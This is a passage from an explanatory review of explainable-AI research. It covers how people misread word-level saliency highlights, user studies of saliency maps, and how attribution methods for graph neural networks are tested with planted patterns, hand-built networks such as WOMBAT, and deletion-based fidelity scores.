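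- **Sentiment:** Strongly positive and strongly negative words got higher ratings than roughly neutral ones.
- **Exposure:** Ratings rose during the experiment and were still rising at the end. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people held back at first to leave room for more extreme cases.
- **Rank:** A word got a lower rating when other words in its sentence were darker, even if its own shade was the same.

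Schuff and colleagues take the effect of sentiment as a sign that people partly answered the easier question of which words they would have found important themselves. Some comments support this. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they didn't see why a full stop would matter. This is worrying because a reader who discounts a strange but faithful highlight, such as the one on "henry" in the newsgroup classifier, would miss the fault it reveals.

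The effect of rank shows that the choice of colour scale affects what readers take a highlight to mean. One participant counted four shades in a sentence and rated the word 3 because its shade was the third darkest. For such a reader, a single outlier changes the meaning of every other colour. Other participants treated very pale words as if they had no colour, and one of them wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name".

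### German sentences and real scores

Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with a supposed fact-checking model and 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings of words in German sentences. In a third study, 60 new participants rated English review sentences shown with integrated gradients scores from a real sentiment model. They saw 50 sentences in the ordinary colours and 100 in two alternative displays. The table shows which factors significantly affected the ratings, for the ordinary colours only.

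| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exposure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes |
| Position, capitals and grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

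Word length was the only factor that distorted ratings in all three studies, though the German ratings levelled off at about 15 characters instead of falling after eight. In German, numbers, expressions of time such as "today", and words in capitals got higher ratings. Schuff and colleagues suggest that such words matter more to people when they judge facts than when they judge sentiment.

The sentiment effect is somewhat uncertain because it was absent with real scores. However, that comparison used about 3,000 ratings instead of 7,500, so it could have missed a small effect.

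### Bar charts and corrected colours

The two alternative displays in the third study were meant to remove the distortions. One replaced the colours with a bar above each word. Bars give every word the same drawing area, and readers can judge them against a fixed top and bottom. The other display kept the colours, but Schuff and colleagues used the statistical model from their first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and made those words paler or darker to compensate.

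The bars almost completely removed the effect of word length, which supports the idea that the coloured area had caused it. They also lowered ratings overall. The corrected colours removed the effect of exposure but replaced the old distortion from word length with a different, equally strong one. The correction worked less well with readers than it had in three printed examples, where it removed 84 to 100 percent of the bias the statistical model predicted.

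Neither display helped with most of the other factors. Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars to reduce the effect of rank, since each bar has its own fixed scale, but the bars did not reduce it. Bars are still a reasonable choice for a single sentence. In a graph with thirteen abstracts, bars above every word would take up a lot of space, so a designer would probably have to show them for only one selected paper.

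### The word next door

A word's neighbours can also change how important it looks. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked 100 people to rate how important words in 150 Wikipedia sentences were to a supposed fact-checking model. In one experiment, 64 people saw random scores, and in the other, 36 saw SHAP scores from a real model.

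The effect depended on whether the two words belonged together, as "New" and "York" do. In the experiment with random scores, a darker "New" tended to make a moderately dark "York" look more important. A darker neighbour from outside the phrase, such as "since" in "New York since", made "York" look less important. Psychologists have found both patterns in other kinds of judgement. They call a shift towards the neighbour assimilation and a shift away from it contrast.

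With SHAP scores, the pattern changed, and both effects came from the neighbour to the right within the same phrase, with assimilation for pale words and contrast for words of medium shade. Some of the effects with random scores only just reached statistical significance. The two experiments are good evidence that neighbours matter, but a designer could not use them to predict how a particular word will look. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study only as a proof that such effects exist in one common setting.

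They also reproduced the effects of word length, exposure, capitals and grammatical role with both kinds of scores, but sentence length and rank had no significant effect with random scores.

Their results cast doubt on colouring single words in explanations. Scoring each word separately leaves out interactions between words, and readers seem to blend the scores within a phrase. Colouring the whole phrase would avoid the blending, but a program would need to identify which words the model treats as a unit.

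### Highlights inside a graph

These findings about perception all come from plain text, with participants rating one word in one sentence at a time. It is unknown whether the distortions are the same for words inside the nodes of a citation network or a rumour thread.

Some of these distortions could well be stronger in graph displays. If a larger coloured area makes a word look more important, a paper with a long abstract may look more important than one with a short title. If people judge shades relative to each other, the words in neighbouring boxes may also affect the rating. But readers might look at the boxes first and pay little attention to single words, in which case the distortions within a sentence would matter less. Only an experiment with graph displays could settle this.

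Habibi, Baghershahi and colleagues point out in *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2024) that graphs are also harder to read than sentences. A program can draw the same graph in many ways, so readers may not recognise that two explanations are identical, and following many links takes effort. They found only two papers on helping people understand GNN explanations, one about new uses for existing drugs and the other about recommendations. In the drug study, experts wanted more specific details and did not find the system's abstractions useful.

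In an earlier experiment, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, asked ten people with experience of Google Scholar to rate explanations of a GNN's predictions on Cora. The researchers chose five papers and made two small explanatory graphs for each, one that reproduced the GNN's prediction well and one that reproduced it poorly. For each small graph, participants saw the full graph, the small graph and two versions of the small graph with some links removed. Colours showed each node's predicted class, and bar charts showed the predicted probabilities. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how well the small graph reproduced the prediction, how important the removed parts were and how far they would accept the small graph's probabilities in place of the originals.

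People accepted the probabilities more readily when the small graph reproduced the original prediction well. Removed parts seemed more important when removing them had changed the probabilities a lot. Acceptance was highest when both conditions held.

Liu and colleagues call the first property simulatability, but they calculated it by comparing the GNN's outputs on the two graphs. Participants did not have to predict what the GNN would do, because the bar charts already showed the answer. The experiment therefore tests whether people accept explanations that look consistent with the displayed numbers, not whether they understand the GNN. It also does not test highlights, because the colours stood for classes instead of attributions. The 100 answers to each question came from only ten people and five papers, so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent answers would be.

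Other studies of graphs mostly measure people's preferences, which show how plausible an explanation looks but not what people learned from it. In *Path-based summary explanations for graph recommenders (extended version)* (2024), 30 students chose a summary graph over separate paths in 78.67 percent of cases. In *Discrete Subgraph Sampling for Interpretable Graph based Visual Question Answering* (2024), people saw pairs of graphs with highlighted nodes and marked the one they preferred. Surveys in *GnnXemplar* (2025) and *GraphXAIN* (2024) compared graph displays with written explanations.

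### Predicting what a model will do

A more demanding test is to ask people what the model will output for a new input. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people to predict whether an image classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in 14 new photographs. As examples, all participants saw 12 similar photographs with the classifier's answers, and half also saw LRP highlights on these examples.

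The highlights helped a little. People who saw them predicted 60.7 percent of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1 percent for people who did not, and guessing would give 50 percent. They also mentioned more features that a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, and fewer general properties, such as the background or image quality. That focus can be a disadvantage if the classifier relies on contrast or lighting, which no highlighted area can show.

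Across both groups, people did much better when the classifier was right. They correctly predicted 79.4 percent of its successes, but only 36.7 percent of the cases where it missed an animal and 46.9 percent of the cases where it reported one that was not there. They expected the classifier to be right in about two thirds of the cases, but it was right in only 43 percent. The people who saw highlights also did worse than chance on the errors, where a warning would be most useful.

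*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, but they commonly had no effect or even made it worse. They helped more often in tasks about the AI than in tasks about the image itself. In tasks about the AI, they usually helped only when the AI was wrong, while in tasks about the image, they usually helped only when the AI was right.

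None of this shows whether better highlights would have led to better predictions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 200 people and artificial curves. Each curve contained a short peak or valley that determined its class, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A highlight marked where to look, but people had to learn that a peak meant one class and a valley the other. Because Baer and colleagues had simulated the AI, they knew where the highlight belonged and could shift it by a chosen amount. Each participant practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback.

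| Overlap of the highlight with the decisive part | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

At 70 percent overlap, the highlights had lost most of their value, and shifting them further made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Individual results varied widely around the averages. Even with perfect highlights, some people predicted very well while others did little better than guessing. At 70 and 55 percent, nobody got more than three quarters of the curves right.

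Some people predicted the answers accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. People's ratings of the explanations matched their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. This is a reason to distrust surveys in which users say they found an explanation clear.

Baer and colleagues chose curves because people have no prior knowledge of them. Readers of a citation graph know a lot about words, which could help them recover from a misplaced highlight or lead them to a plausible but wrong interpretation. The experiment also had no group without highlights, so it does not show how much the perfect highlights helped. Shifting a highlight along a curve differs from shading the wrong word, so the 70 percent mark cannot be used as a threshold for text.

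### Making decisions and fixing models

Studies with text more often measure whether highlights improve people's decisions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people made tutoring decisions with suggestions from an AI, some of which were wrong. Highlights in the text had no significant effect on how often people followed the wrong suggestions, whereas written reasoning led people to follow them more often.

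In an earlier study, summarised by Alqaraawi and colleagues, Lai and Tan asked people to judge whether reviews were fake. Showing explanations without the predicted label improved people's judgements slightly, and showing the label helped far more. Highlighted words also increased trust in the predictions, even when the highlights were random, so increased trust doesn't show that an explanation is right.

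The benefit may be small because people do not judge reviews word by word. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews. The interviewees looked for details of real experience, a coherent story, believable emotions and the writer's intentions, none of which belongs to a single word. In a later test with 166 people, LRP word highlights did worse than written explanations on several measures, including how understandable people found them. These measures were mostly people's opinions of the explanations, so they do not show how well people understood the classifier.

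The evidence is more encouraging when people use explanations to correct a model. According to Alqaraawi and colleagues, participants in a study by Kulesza and others improved a simple e-mail classifier with the help of explanations that showed the importance of single words. Ribeiro and others asked people to remove words that seemed unlikely to be useful on new texts, and after several rounds the classifier did better on such texts. This second study had no group that worked without explanations, so the participants might have chosen the same words without them. Both classifiers worked on plain text, where removing a word removes its influence, but in a GNN the same word may still affect the prediction through a neighbouring paper.

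## Do highlights find the right nodes when the model's rule is known?

To check a highlight, researchers need to know which nodes the model used. They usually don't know this for a trained GNN, so in many tests they put a pattern into the data, train a GNN to detect it, and count how many of the highlighted nodes belong to the pattern. But the GNN may have learned another way to get the labels right, so the pattern's nodes may not be the ones it used. Some newer tests avoid this problem by setting the GNN's weights by hand, so that its rule is known exactly.

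### Why a planted pattern is a poor answer key

Suppose a researcher generates citation graphs and adds two papers, P and Q, to every graph about reinforcement learning and to no others. The answer key lists both papers as the nodes to highlight, but a GNN can label every graph correctly from P alone. If it does, a faithful explanation would highlight only P, and the test would count Q as a miss. A method that highlighted both would get a perfect score despite describing the model incorrectly.

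Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) raised this objection to the usual tests in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) takes up their argument and describes several ways the comparison can fail. When more than one pattern leads to the right label, as with P and Q, the model may use only one of them. Even when only one pattern does, a poorly trained model may rely on something else. In some datasets, picking nodes or edges at random recovers the pattern, so a high score is no evidence that a method works.

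A common planted pattern is a "house" of five nodes, a square with a triangle on top. If the rest of each graph contains no triangles, a GNN can label the graphs correctly by detecting triangles alone, and a faithful explanation of that GNN would miss two of the five nodes. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) lists three areas where tests of explanations commonly go wrong, one of which is generating artificial data.

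A GNN that has to tell houses from rings needs to detect only one shape, because the model's constants can make the other class the default. If it detects only houses, it has no evidence to highlight in a graph with a ring, although the answer key marks the ring. Two architectures can also learn different rules from the same data, in which case no single answer key fits both.

Faber and colleagues built three benchmarks, named infection, community and saturation in their code. According to *GraphFramEx* (2022), they tested plain gradient, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer, PGM-Explainer and occlusion, which removes parts of the input and measures the effect.

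Planted patterns still have some value. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explanation methods on three datasets, both by how well the highlighted part matched the planted pattern and by whether it was necessary and sufficient for the model's prediction. The two sets of scores were highly correlated, so the models had probably learned something close to the planted pattern on those datasets. But the correlation is between methods' average scores, so it doesn't show that the planted pattern is the correct explanation for a particular graph.

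### Molecules as test cases

Some tests use real chemical patterns instead of invented ones. In older datasets such as MUTAG and Benzene, a GNN has to detect a nitro group or an aromatic ring, and a correct explanation highlights the atoms in that pattern. An early benchmark for attribution methods, *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020), added tasks with two patterns, where an explanation that marks only one of them fails. One task combines fluoride with a carbonyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom), and the other combines an alkane with a carbonyl group.

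*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) has 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks. It responds to complaints that artificial graphs lack the complexity of real ones and that MUTAG is small and limited in its tasks. It also tests explanations on molecules without the pattern, where a good explanation should not single out any atom.

These benchmarks all use trained models, so a bad score can mean either that the explanation method failed or that the model took a shortcut. The True-to-the-Model benchmark avoided this ambiguity by using classifiers with hand-written rules, but only for nodes in artificial graphs. Two of B-XAIC's three researchers later helped do the same for real molecules.

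### A network with weights set by hand

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026), in *WOMBAT*, built 14 GNNs, each of which detects one known group of atoms, called a motif. They chose all the weights themselves and trained nothing. In each network, the nodes are the atoms other than hydrogen. An atom's features record its element and its number of hydrogens, and each edge records the type of bond. The message from atom $u$ to atom $v$ is

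$$m_{uv} = \text{ReLU}(W_1 x_u) \odot \text{ReLU}(W_2 x_v) \odot \text{ReLU}(W_3 e_{uv})$$

where $x_u$ and $x_v$ are the atoms' vectors, $e_{uv}$ describes the bond, and $\odot$ multiplies the three vectors entry by entry. An entry of the message is positive only if the sender, the receiver and the bond are all of the right kind. Each atom adds up its messages. A negative constant followed by a ReLU then works as a counter. If every matching message is worth 1 and the constant is −3, for example, the result is positive only for an atom with at least four matching neighbours.

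One of the simplest networks detects Pattern 12, a carbon atom with exactly one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen atom and a single bond to some other atom. After one round of message passing, the first entry of the carbon's vector is positive if the carbon has the double bond, and the second is positive if it has the single bond. The product of the two entries is positive only if the carbon has both bonds. The largest network, for Pattern 3, needs seven rounds.

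Let $p_v$ be the product of all the entries in atom $v$'s final vector. Matuszek and colleagues tried two readouts for turning these products into a prediction for the whole molecule:

$$r_1 = \max_v\, p_v, \qquad r_2 = \text{ReLU}\Big(1 - \prod_v \text{ReLU}(1 - p_v)\Big)$$

The maximum readout, $r_1$, and the capped readout, $r_2$, are both positive if at least one atom has a positive product. The maximum readout can take any positive value, while the capped readout never exceeds 1. The networks made no mistakes on millions of molecules from the PubChem database, including many that lack the motif but contain similar parts.

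### Seven methods on fourteen motifs

Matuszek and colleagues then ran seven explanation methods on up to 10,000 molecules per motif, except for the two slowest, Shapley value sampling and SubgraphX, which they ran on at most 100. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random atom from the motif above a random atom outside it. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The table gives each method's average score over the 14 motifs and the number of motifs for which it ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule.

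| Method | Average, maximum readout | Average, capped readout | Perfect motifs, maximum | Perfect motifs, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 | 1 | 11 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 | 2 | 2 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0 | 0 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0 | 1 |
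| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0 | 0 |

Matuszek and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods and Shapley value sampling clearly beat GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. All three gradient-based methods do so for the maximum readout, but integrated gradients is the only one of the three that does for the capped readout, because plain gradient and input times gradient give every atom a score of zero.

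This collapse is a clear case of the saturation problem. When the motif is present, $p_v$ is at least 1 for some atom, so the inner ReLU outputs 0 and slight changes in the input don't affect the prediction. Integrated gradients avoid the problem, as they did in the saturated model from two papers.

The maximum readout causes a different problem, which also arose in the earlier example of the two sick contacts. In a molecule with two copies of the motif, the copy with the smaller product stays white. All three gradient-based methods lose points for this because the answer key marks every copy. Whether they should is debatable, since the output depends only on the larger product. Even when researchers fully know a model's rule, they still have to decide whether a second, redundant copy counts as important. Matuszek and colleagues themselves say that this readout can unfairly confuse explanation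 methods.

In molecules without the motif, a method passed if no atom's score stood out from the rest. The test excluded SubgraphX because it always selects a group of atoms. The other six methods passed every time, apart from a single failure by PGExplainer in 140,000 molecules. Passing doesn't show that a method can find the motif when it is present, because a method that gives every atom a score of zero also passes.

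### Why the mask-learning methods did badly

PGExplainer scores an edge from the final vectors of the two atoms it connects. In these networks, most atoms, including many in the motif, end up with a vector of zeros, so PGExplainer must give all edges between such atoms the same score, however long it trains.

PGExplainer did well only on Pattern 12, one of the smallest motifs, and even there it learned to check only for the double bond. This usually worked because a carbon with one hydrogen and a double bond to oxygen nearly always has a single bond to another atom as well. In rare molecules with a formyl anion, which lacks the single bond, PGExplainer highlighted a group that the GNN had correctly rejected as a match.

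GNNExplainer is sensitive to its settings, so Matuszek and colleagues tried 50,000 random combinations of them on a single molecule with Pattern 14, one of the simplest motifs. None gave a correct explanation. They suspected that the sharp thresholds in their networks were the cause and replaced the products with a minimum function, but another 11,000 combinations also failed. They then searched for the best PGExplainer settings on the same motif and trained it seven times with those settings, and it worked in one of the seven runs.

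Shapley value sampling had trouble with large motifs. It adds the parts of a molecule in random order and credits each part with the resulting change in the output. If the output depends on the whole motif being present, most of the credit in each order goes to the part that completes it. With many atoms and bonds and only 100 random orders, some atoms receive little or no credit by chance. The method ranked the atoms perfectly in only 3 of 22 molecules for the large Pattern 3, but in all 100 molecules for two of the smallest motifs. Sampling more orders helped. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, which used trained models, also found that current methods fail when the correct explanation is large.

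### Highlights on atoms that make no difference

With the capped readout, integrated gradients still gave imperfect rankings for three of the motifs. This happened in 39 of 7,660 molecules with Pattern 1, 2 of 31 with Pattern 5, and 173 of 1,137 (about 15 percent) with Pattern 4.

In one of the molecules with Pattern 5, a carbon atom in a ring scored higher than a nitrogen that belongs to the motif, even though the ring atom has no effect on the prediction. When Matuszek and colleagues scaled it up from zero with the rest of the molecule complete, the output never changed. But integrated gradients scale up all the atoms together. Shortly before the molecule is complete, the network's internal signals are still slightly too weak for a full prediction, and the ring atom strengthens them. The method adds this brief effect to the atom's score.

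The arithmetic is easiest to follow for Pattern 4, in which a nitrogen atom carries two short carbon chains and is linked to the rest of the motif by a third carbon. A charged nitrogen can have a fourth carbon neighbour that isn't part of the motif. To count correctly, the network has separate routes for nitrogens with three and with four carbon neighbours. When every feature has the strength $\alpha$, each message is a product of three factors of size $\alpha$, so the entry that detects four carbons is

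$$\text{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3)$$

It is zero until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91 and then rises to 1. During the rise, strengthening any of the four carbons raises the entry, which in turn raises the output. The gradient for the fourth carbon jumps at about $\alpha = 0.96$ and peaks near 0.98, which is enough to rank this carbon above two atoms of the motif.

If the fourth carbon is missing, the network uses the route for three carbons and still predicts 1. The prediction drops to 0 only when the carbon is partly present, which is impossible in a real molecule. The integrated gradients were computed as defined, but they measured the network's behaviour on these impossible molecules. A chemist who sees this carbon shaded would wrongly assume the model needs it.

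### Same predictions, different maps

A single rule can also produce very different highlights, depending on how a network computes it. The first network for Pattern 12 needs one round of message passing, and integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules. Matuszek and colleagues then built a six-round network for the same motif. Four of the rounds only pass on intermediate results, but each atom uses a signal from its neighbours to do this. Every atom with a neighbour sends the signal, so it carries no information in real molecules. The two networks gave the same predictions, but with the second, integrated gradients ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6 percent of the molecules. The scores had spread to atoms around the motif.

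Integrated gradients depend only on a model's outputs along the line from the baseline to the input and on how those outputs change nearby. The two networks must therefore behave differently on inputs between the baseline and a real molecule, although they agree on real molecules. This difference changes the highlights, but no test on real molecules would reveal it.

PGExplainer's results also depended on the implementation. In one version of the Pattern 12 network, it ranked the atoms perfectly every time. In a version that passes the final signal on to the carbon's neighbours, it ranked them perfectly for about 5 percent of the molecules. Its average score on that version was still 0.983, so the average can be high even when almost every map contains an error.

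### A more conventional network

WOMBAT's multiplied messages are unusual, so Matuszek and colleagues built another network by hand from a standard type of layer, GINEConv, to see whether the results carry over. It detects molecules that contain both a carbonyl group and fluorine bonded to another atom, a task modelled on the one from 2020.

The ranking of the methods changed completely. Plain gradient came first with an average of 0.788, while integrated gradients, input times gradient and GNNExplainer all scored about 0.708. PGExplainer scored 0.5. Plain gradient ranked the atoms perfectly in three of the 9,999 molecules, and no other method did so in any.

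The main reason is that this network represents oxygen by a vector of zeros. The oxygen atom matters because it collects the message from the carbon, but its own features add nothing. Input times gradient and integrated gradients therefore leave it white, like paper R in the earlier citation example. The methods also miss the atom next to the fluorine, whose only role is to receive a message. Plain gradient highlights the oxygen, but apparently by accident, through features for other elements that the atom doesn't have.

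Matuszek and colleagues strongly warn against using WOMBAT to rank explanation methods. Their networks show that a failure can happen and why, but not how often it does in trained GNNs. They tested only motifs without rings, and suspect that integrated gradients could do worse in ordinary GNNs, where irrelevant neighbours contribute more to the messages. The GINEConv result supports their warning, because changing the layer type took integrated gradients from nearly perfect to mediocre. Most earlier comparisons would have missed such an effect. Longa and colleagues note that several, including the 2020 taxonomic survey, tested a single architecture.

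Even a perfect score in WOMBAT guarantees only that some cut-off in the ranking of atoms separates the motif from the rest. Readers don't know where that cut-off lies, and the colours may fade gradually across it.

### Planted signals in small gene networks

In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026) combined planted patterns with real medical data and compared plain gradient, integrated gradients, GNNExplainer and LRP.

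For the first part, they generated graphs of 8 to 12 nodes, each with one number representing a gene's activity. They planted four kinds of signal: a single node that determined the class ("needle"), a central node and its neighbours ("hub"), five connected nodes ("pathway"), and a chain of five nodes along which the signal grew stronger ("cascade"). For each kind, they trained a GNN with three rounds of message passing on 300 graphs, and it classified all the test graphs correctly. The table shows the share of total attribution, ignoring signs, that each method gave to the planted nodes in 20 test graphs.

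| Signal | Plain gradient | GNNExplainer | Integrated gradients | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 27% | 17% | 65% | 65% |
| Hub | 77% | 68% | 93% | 92% |
| Pathway | 46% | 50% | 73% | 72% |
| Cascade | 50% | 48% | 78% | 77% |

Integrated gradients and LRP did best on all four signals. In the pathway and cascade graphs, 5 of the 12 nodes carry the signal, so shading every node equally would score 42 percent. Plain gradient and GNNExplainer did only slightly better than that. But a reader who looks only for the darkest node would have been better off with plain gradient, which gave the needle its highest score in every graph. Integrated gradients and LRP did so in 70 percent of them.

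Higgins and colleagues also report how often at least one planted node was among the top five. For most methods, this was true in every graph, but with 5 planted nodes out of 12, a random choice of five would include at least one 97 percent of the time.

They attribute the differences in their results to the explanation methods, because all the models were perfectly accurate. But accuracy doesn't show which nodes a model used. In the hub graphs, the neighbours have values of about +2 in one class and −2 in the other, with noise of about 0.3, so any one neighbour reveals the class. A GNN could use one and ignore the others, and a method that faithfully showed this would score lower. The comparison is good evidence that the methods highlight different things, but weaker evidence that integrated gradients and LRP are more faithful.

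A second experiment, on four versions of LRP, probably shows the effect of a weak model. Its GNN for the needle graphs was right only about 80 percent of the time. The version of LRP from the first experiment gave the needle the highest score in 27 percent of the graphs, down from 70 percent. The rule for sharing out relevance hadn't changed, so the drop may well reflect what this GNN had learned.

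### Known cancer genes as an answer key

In the second part, Higgins and colleagues trained the same kind of GNN to distinguish 1,109 samples of breast cancer from 113 samples of normal tissue. The nodes were genes, the features were their measured activity, and the 100,000 edges linked genes whose proteins interact. The GNN reached 89.7 percent balanced accuracy, a measure that gives both classes equal weight. The researchers then checked whether the explanations highlighted the areas around four well-known cancer genes: TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC.

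With integrated gradients, the average score in these neighbourhoods was 4.4 to 11.2 times as high as elsewhere. The ratio was 2.0 to 2.8 for plain gradient, 0.6 to 2.9 for LRP and below 0.3 for GNNExplainer. The methods rank differently by AUROC. Plain gradient scored 0.56 to 0.60, but integrated gradients scored 0.26 to 0.29, so it typically ranked a gene near one of the four below a gene elsewhere. Its average can still be higher in these neighbourhoods because a few genes had very high scores. Among the 50 highest-scoring genes, 24 were in MYC's neighbourhood, compared with about 5 expected by chance. A display would show a few very dark genes near MYC and about two thousand pale ones.

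Integrated gradients and LRP scored the four cancer genes zero and their direct neighbours much higher. Higgins and colleagues call this the "eye of the storm" and suggest that the signal is spread over the neighbourhood. A simpler possibility is that measurements for these genes were missing and recorded as zeros, since both methods give zero features a score of zero when the baseline is zero. Plain gradient can give zero features a nonzero score, and it gave ESR1 and TP53 clearly positive scores.

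Higgins and colleagues then used the pattern to search for important genes by comparing the scores around each gene with those further away. Compared with integrated gradients, combining the rankings from three methods raised TP53 from 79th place to 5th and BRCA1 from 900th to 149th, but lowered ESR1 from 20th to 70th and MYC from 27th to 151st.

All of these results measure agreement with what biologists already know, so they are evidence that the explanations are plausible. A GNN could use entirely different genes to tell tumours from normal tissue, and a faithful explanation would then leave out the four well-known genes. Higgins and colleagues treat the genes they found as hypotheses and call for further checks, including tests of how much the explanations depend on the model.

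### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

The parameter-randomisation check from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* doesn't require knowing which highlights are correct. Researchers replace a network's learned weights with random numbers and compute the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't show what the network has learned.

For a linear GNN, the result follows from the gradient formula, $(A^L)_{ij}\, w$. Randomizing the weights changes only $w$, so plain gradient ranks the nodes in the same order and fails the check. Input times gradient can pass the check. In the example where T averages itself with P, Q and R, the weights (2, −1) gave T, P, Q and R the scores 0.25, 0.5, −0.25 and 0. With the random weights (−1, 3), the scores become 0.5, −0.25, 0.75 and 0, so the darkest red moves from P to Q.

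In a GNN with ReLUs, changing the weights also changes which paths are active, so the plain gradient map would change somewhat. The size of that change has to be measured for each architecture.

Such a check would be useful in the breast-cancer study, where the gene scores that Higgins and colleagues derived from integrated gradients rose with a gene's number of links (rank correlation 0.72). Important genes tend to have many links, but message passing could favour genes with many links even in an untrained network. If a GNN with random weights produced nearly the same ranking, the ranking would mostly reflect the map of protein interactions rather than anything the trained GNN had learned about cancer.

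A map can pass the check and still be wrong. In the six-round network for Pattern 12, the integrated gradients scores depend on the weights, so random weights would almost certainly change them. Yet even with the correct weights, the scores ranked the atoms wrongly in more than nine out of ten molecules.

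## Can deleting the highlighted parts show whether they mattered?

Deletion tests don't require knowing in advance which parts of the input should matter. A program removes the highlighted nodes, edges or words, runs the trained GNN again and compares the new output with the original. If the highlighted parts mattered, the output should change. Scores of this kind are called fidelity, and most comparisons of GNN explanations use them when there is no known rule to check against.

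### Removing the highlight or keeping only the highlight

Let $f(G)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the graph $G$, and let $H$ be the highlighted part. The two usual scores are

$$\text{Fid}_+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus H), \qquad \text{Fid}_- = f(G) - f(H)$$

$\text{Fid}_+$ is the change in the prediction when the highlighted part is removed, and $\text{Fid}_-$ is the change when only that part is kept. Researchers average both over many graphs. A high $\text{Fid}_+$ means the highlighted part was necessary for the prediction, and a $\text{Fid}_-$ near zero means it was sufficient. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) combines the two into a "characterization score", the harmonic mean of $\text{Fid}_+$ and $1 - \text{Fid}_-$.

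Papers use these names differently. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) uses "sufficiency" for the score that the survey links to necessity, and *QGShap* (2025) swaps the plus and minus signs. Anyone comparing figures from two papers has to check which test each one used.

The table shows the scores for the three models of P and Q. Removing a paper here means setting its mention of reinforcement learning to zero.

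| Model | Highlighted | Change when removed | Change when kept alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | P | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half a point each | P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any of the three | P and Q | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If either mention is enough and only P is highlighted, both changes are zero, so P is enough but not needed. If both mentions are necessary, P is needed but not enough. The combined score is zero in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Highlighting both papers gets perfect scores in all three models, just as SubgraphX's group score was the same for all three.

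Highlighting the whole graph also gets a perfect $\text{Fid}_-$, and usually a high $\text{Fid}_+$. The scores therefore mean little unless the reader knows the size of the highlighted part.

Some versions of this test use labels instead of probabilities. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) compares the model's label with the true one before and after removal. If the model misclassified a paper and removing the highlighted part corrects the mistake, the score for that paper is −1, even though the highlighted part may be exactly what caused the mistake.

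### What "remove" means on a graph

In the model that averages T with the three papers it cites, the output is 0.5. Setting Q's features to zero raises it to 0.75. Deleting Q raises it to 1.0 because, as with R earlier, the average then covers only three papers. Replacing Q's features with those of the average paper, (0.5, 0.5), gives 0.875.

The choice also affects whether P seems to matter more than Q. Zeroing P's features lowers the output by 0.5, twice the effect of zeroing Q's. Deleting P also lowers the output by 0.5, but deleting Q raises it by 0.5, so the two effects are the same size.

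*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) draws a similar distinction for edges. Structural deletion removes the edge from the graph and recomputes everything that depends on it, such as averages and attention weights. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets its message to zero.

Deleting an edge and setting its message to zero give the same result if an extra message of zero never changes a node's combined input and the weights of the remaining messages don't depend on which edges exist. A graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the messages from each node's neighbours, meets both conditions. Averaging breaks the first, because a zero still counts in the denominator. Graph convolutional networks (GCNs) and graph attention networks break the second. On a small test graph with untrained networks, the largest gap between the class scores from the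 two methods was 0 for GIN, 0.41 for a network that averages, 0.61 for a GCN and 0.72 for GATv2, a newer attention network.

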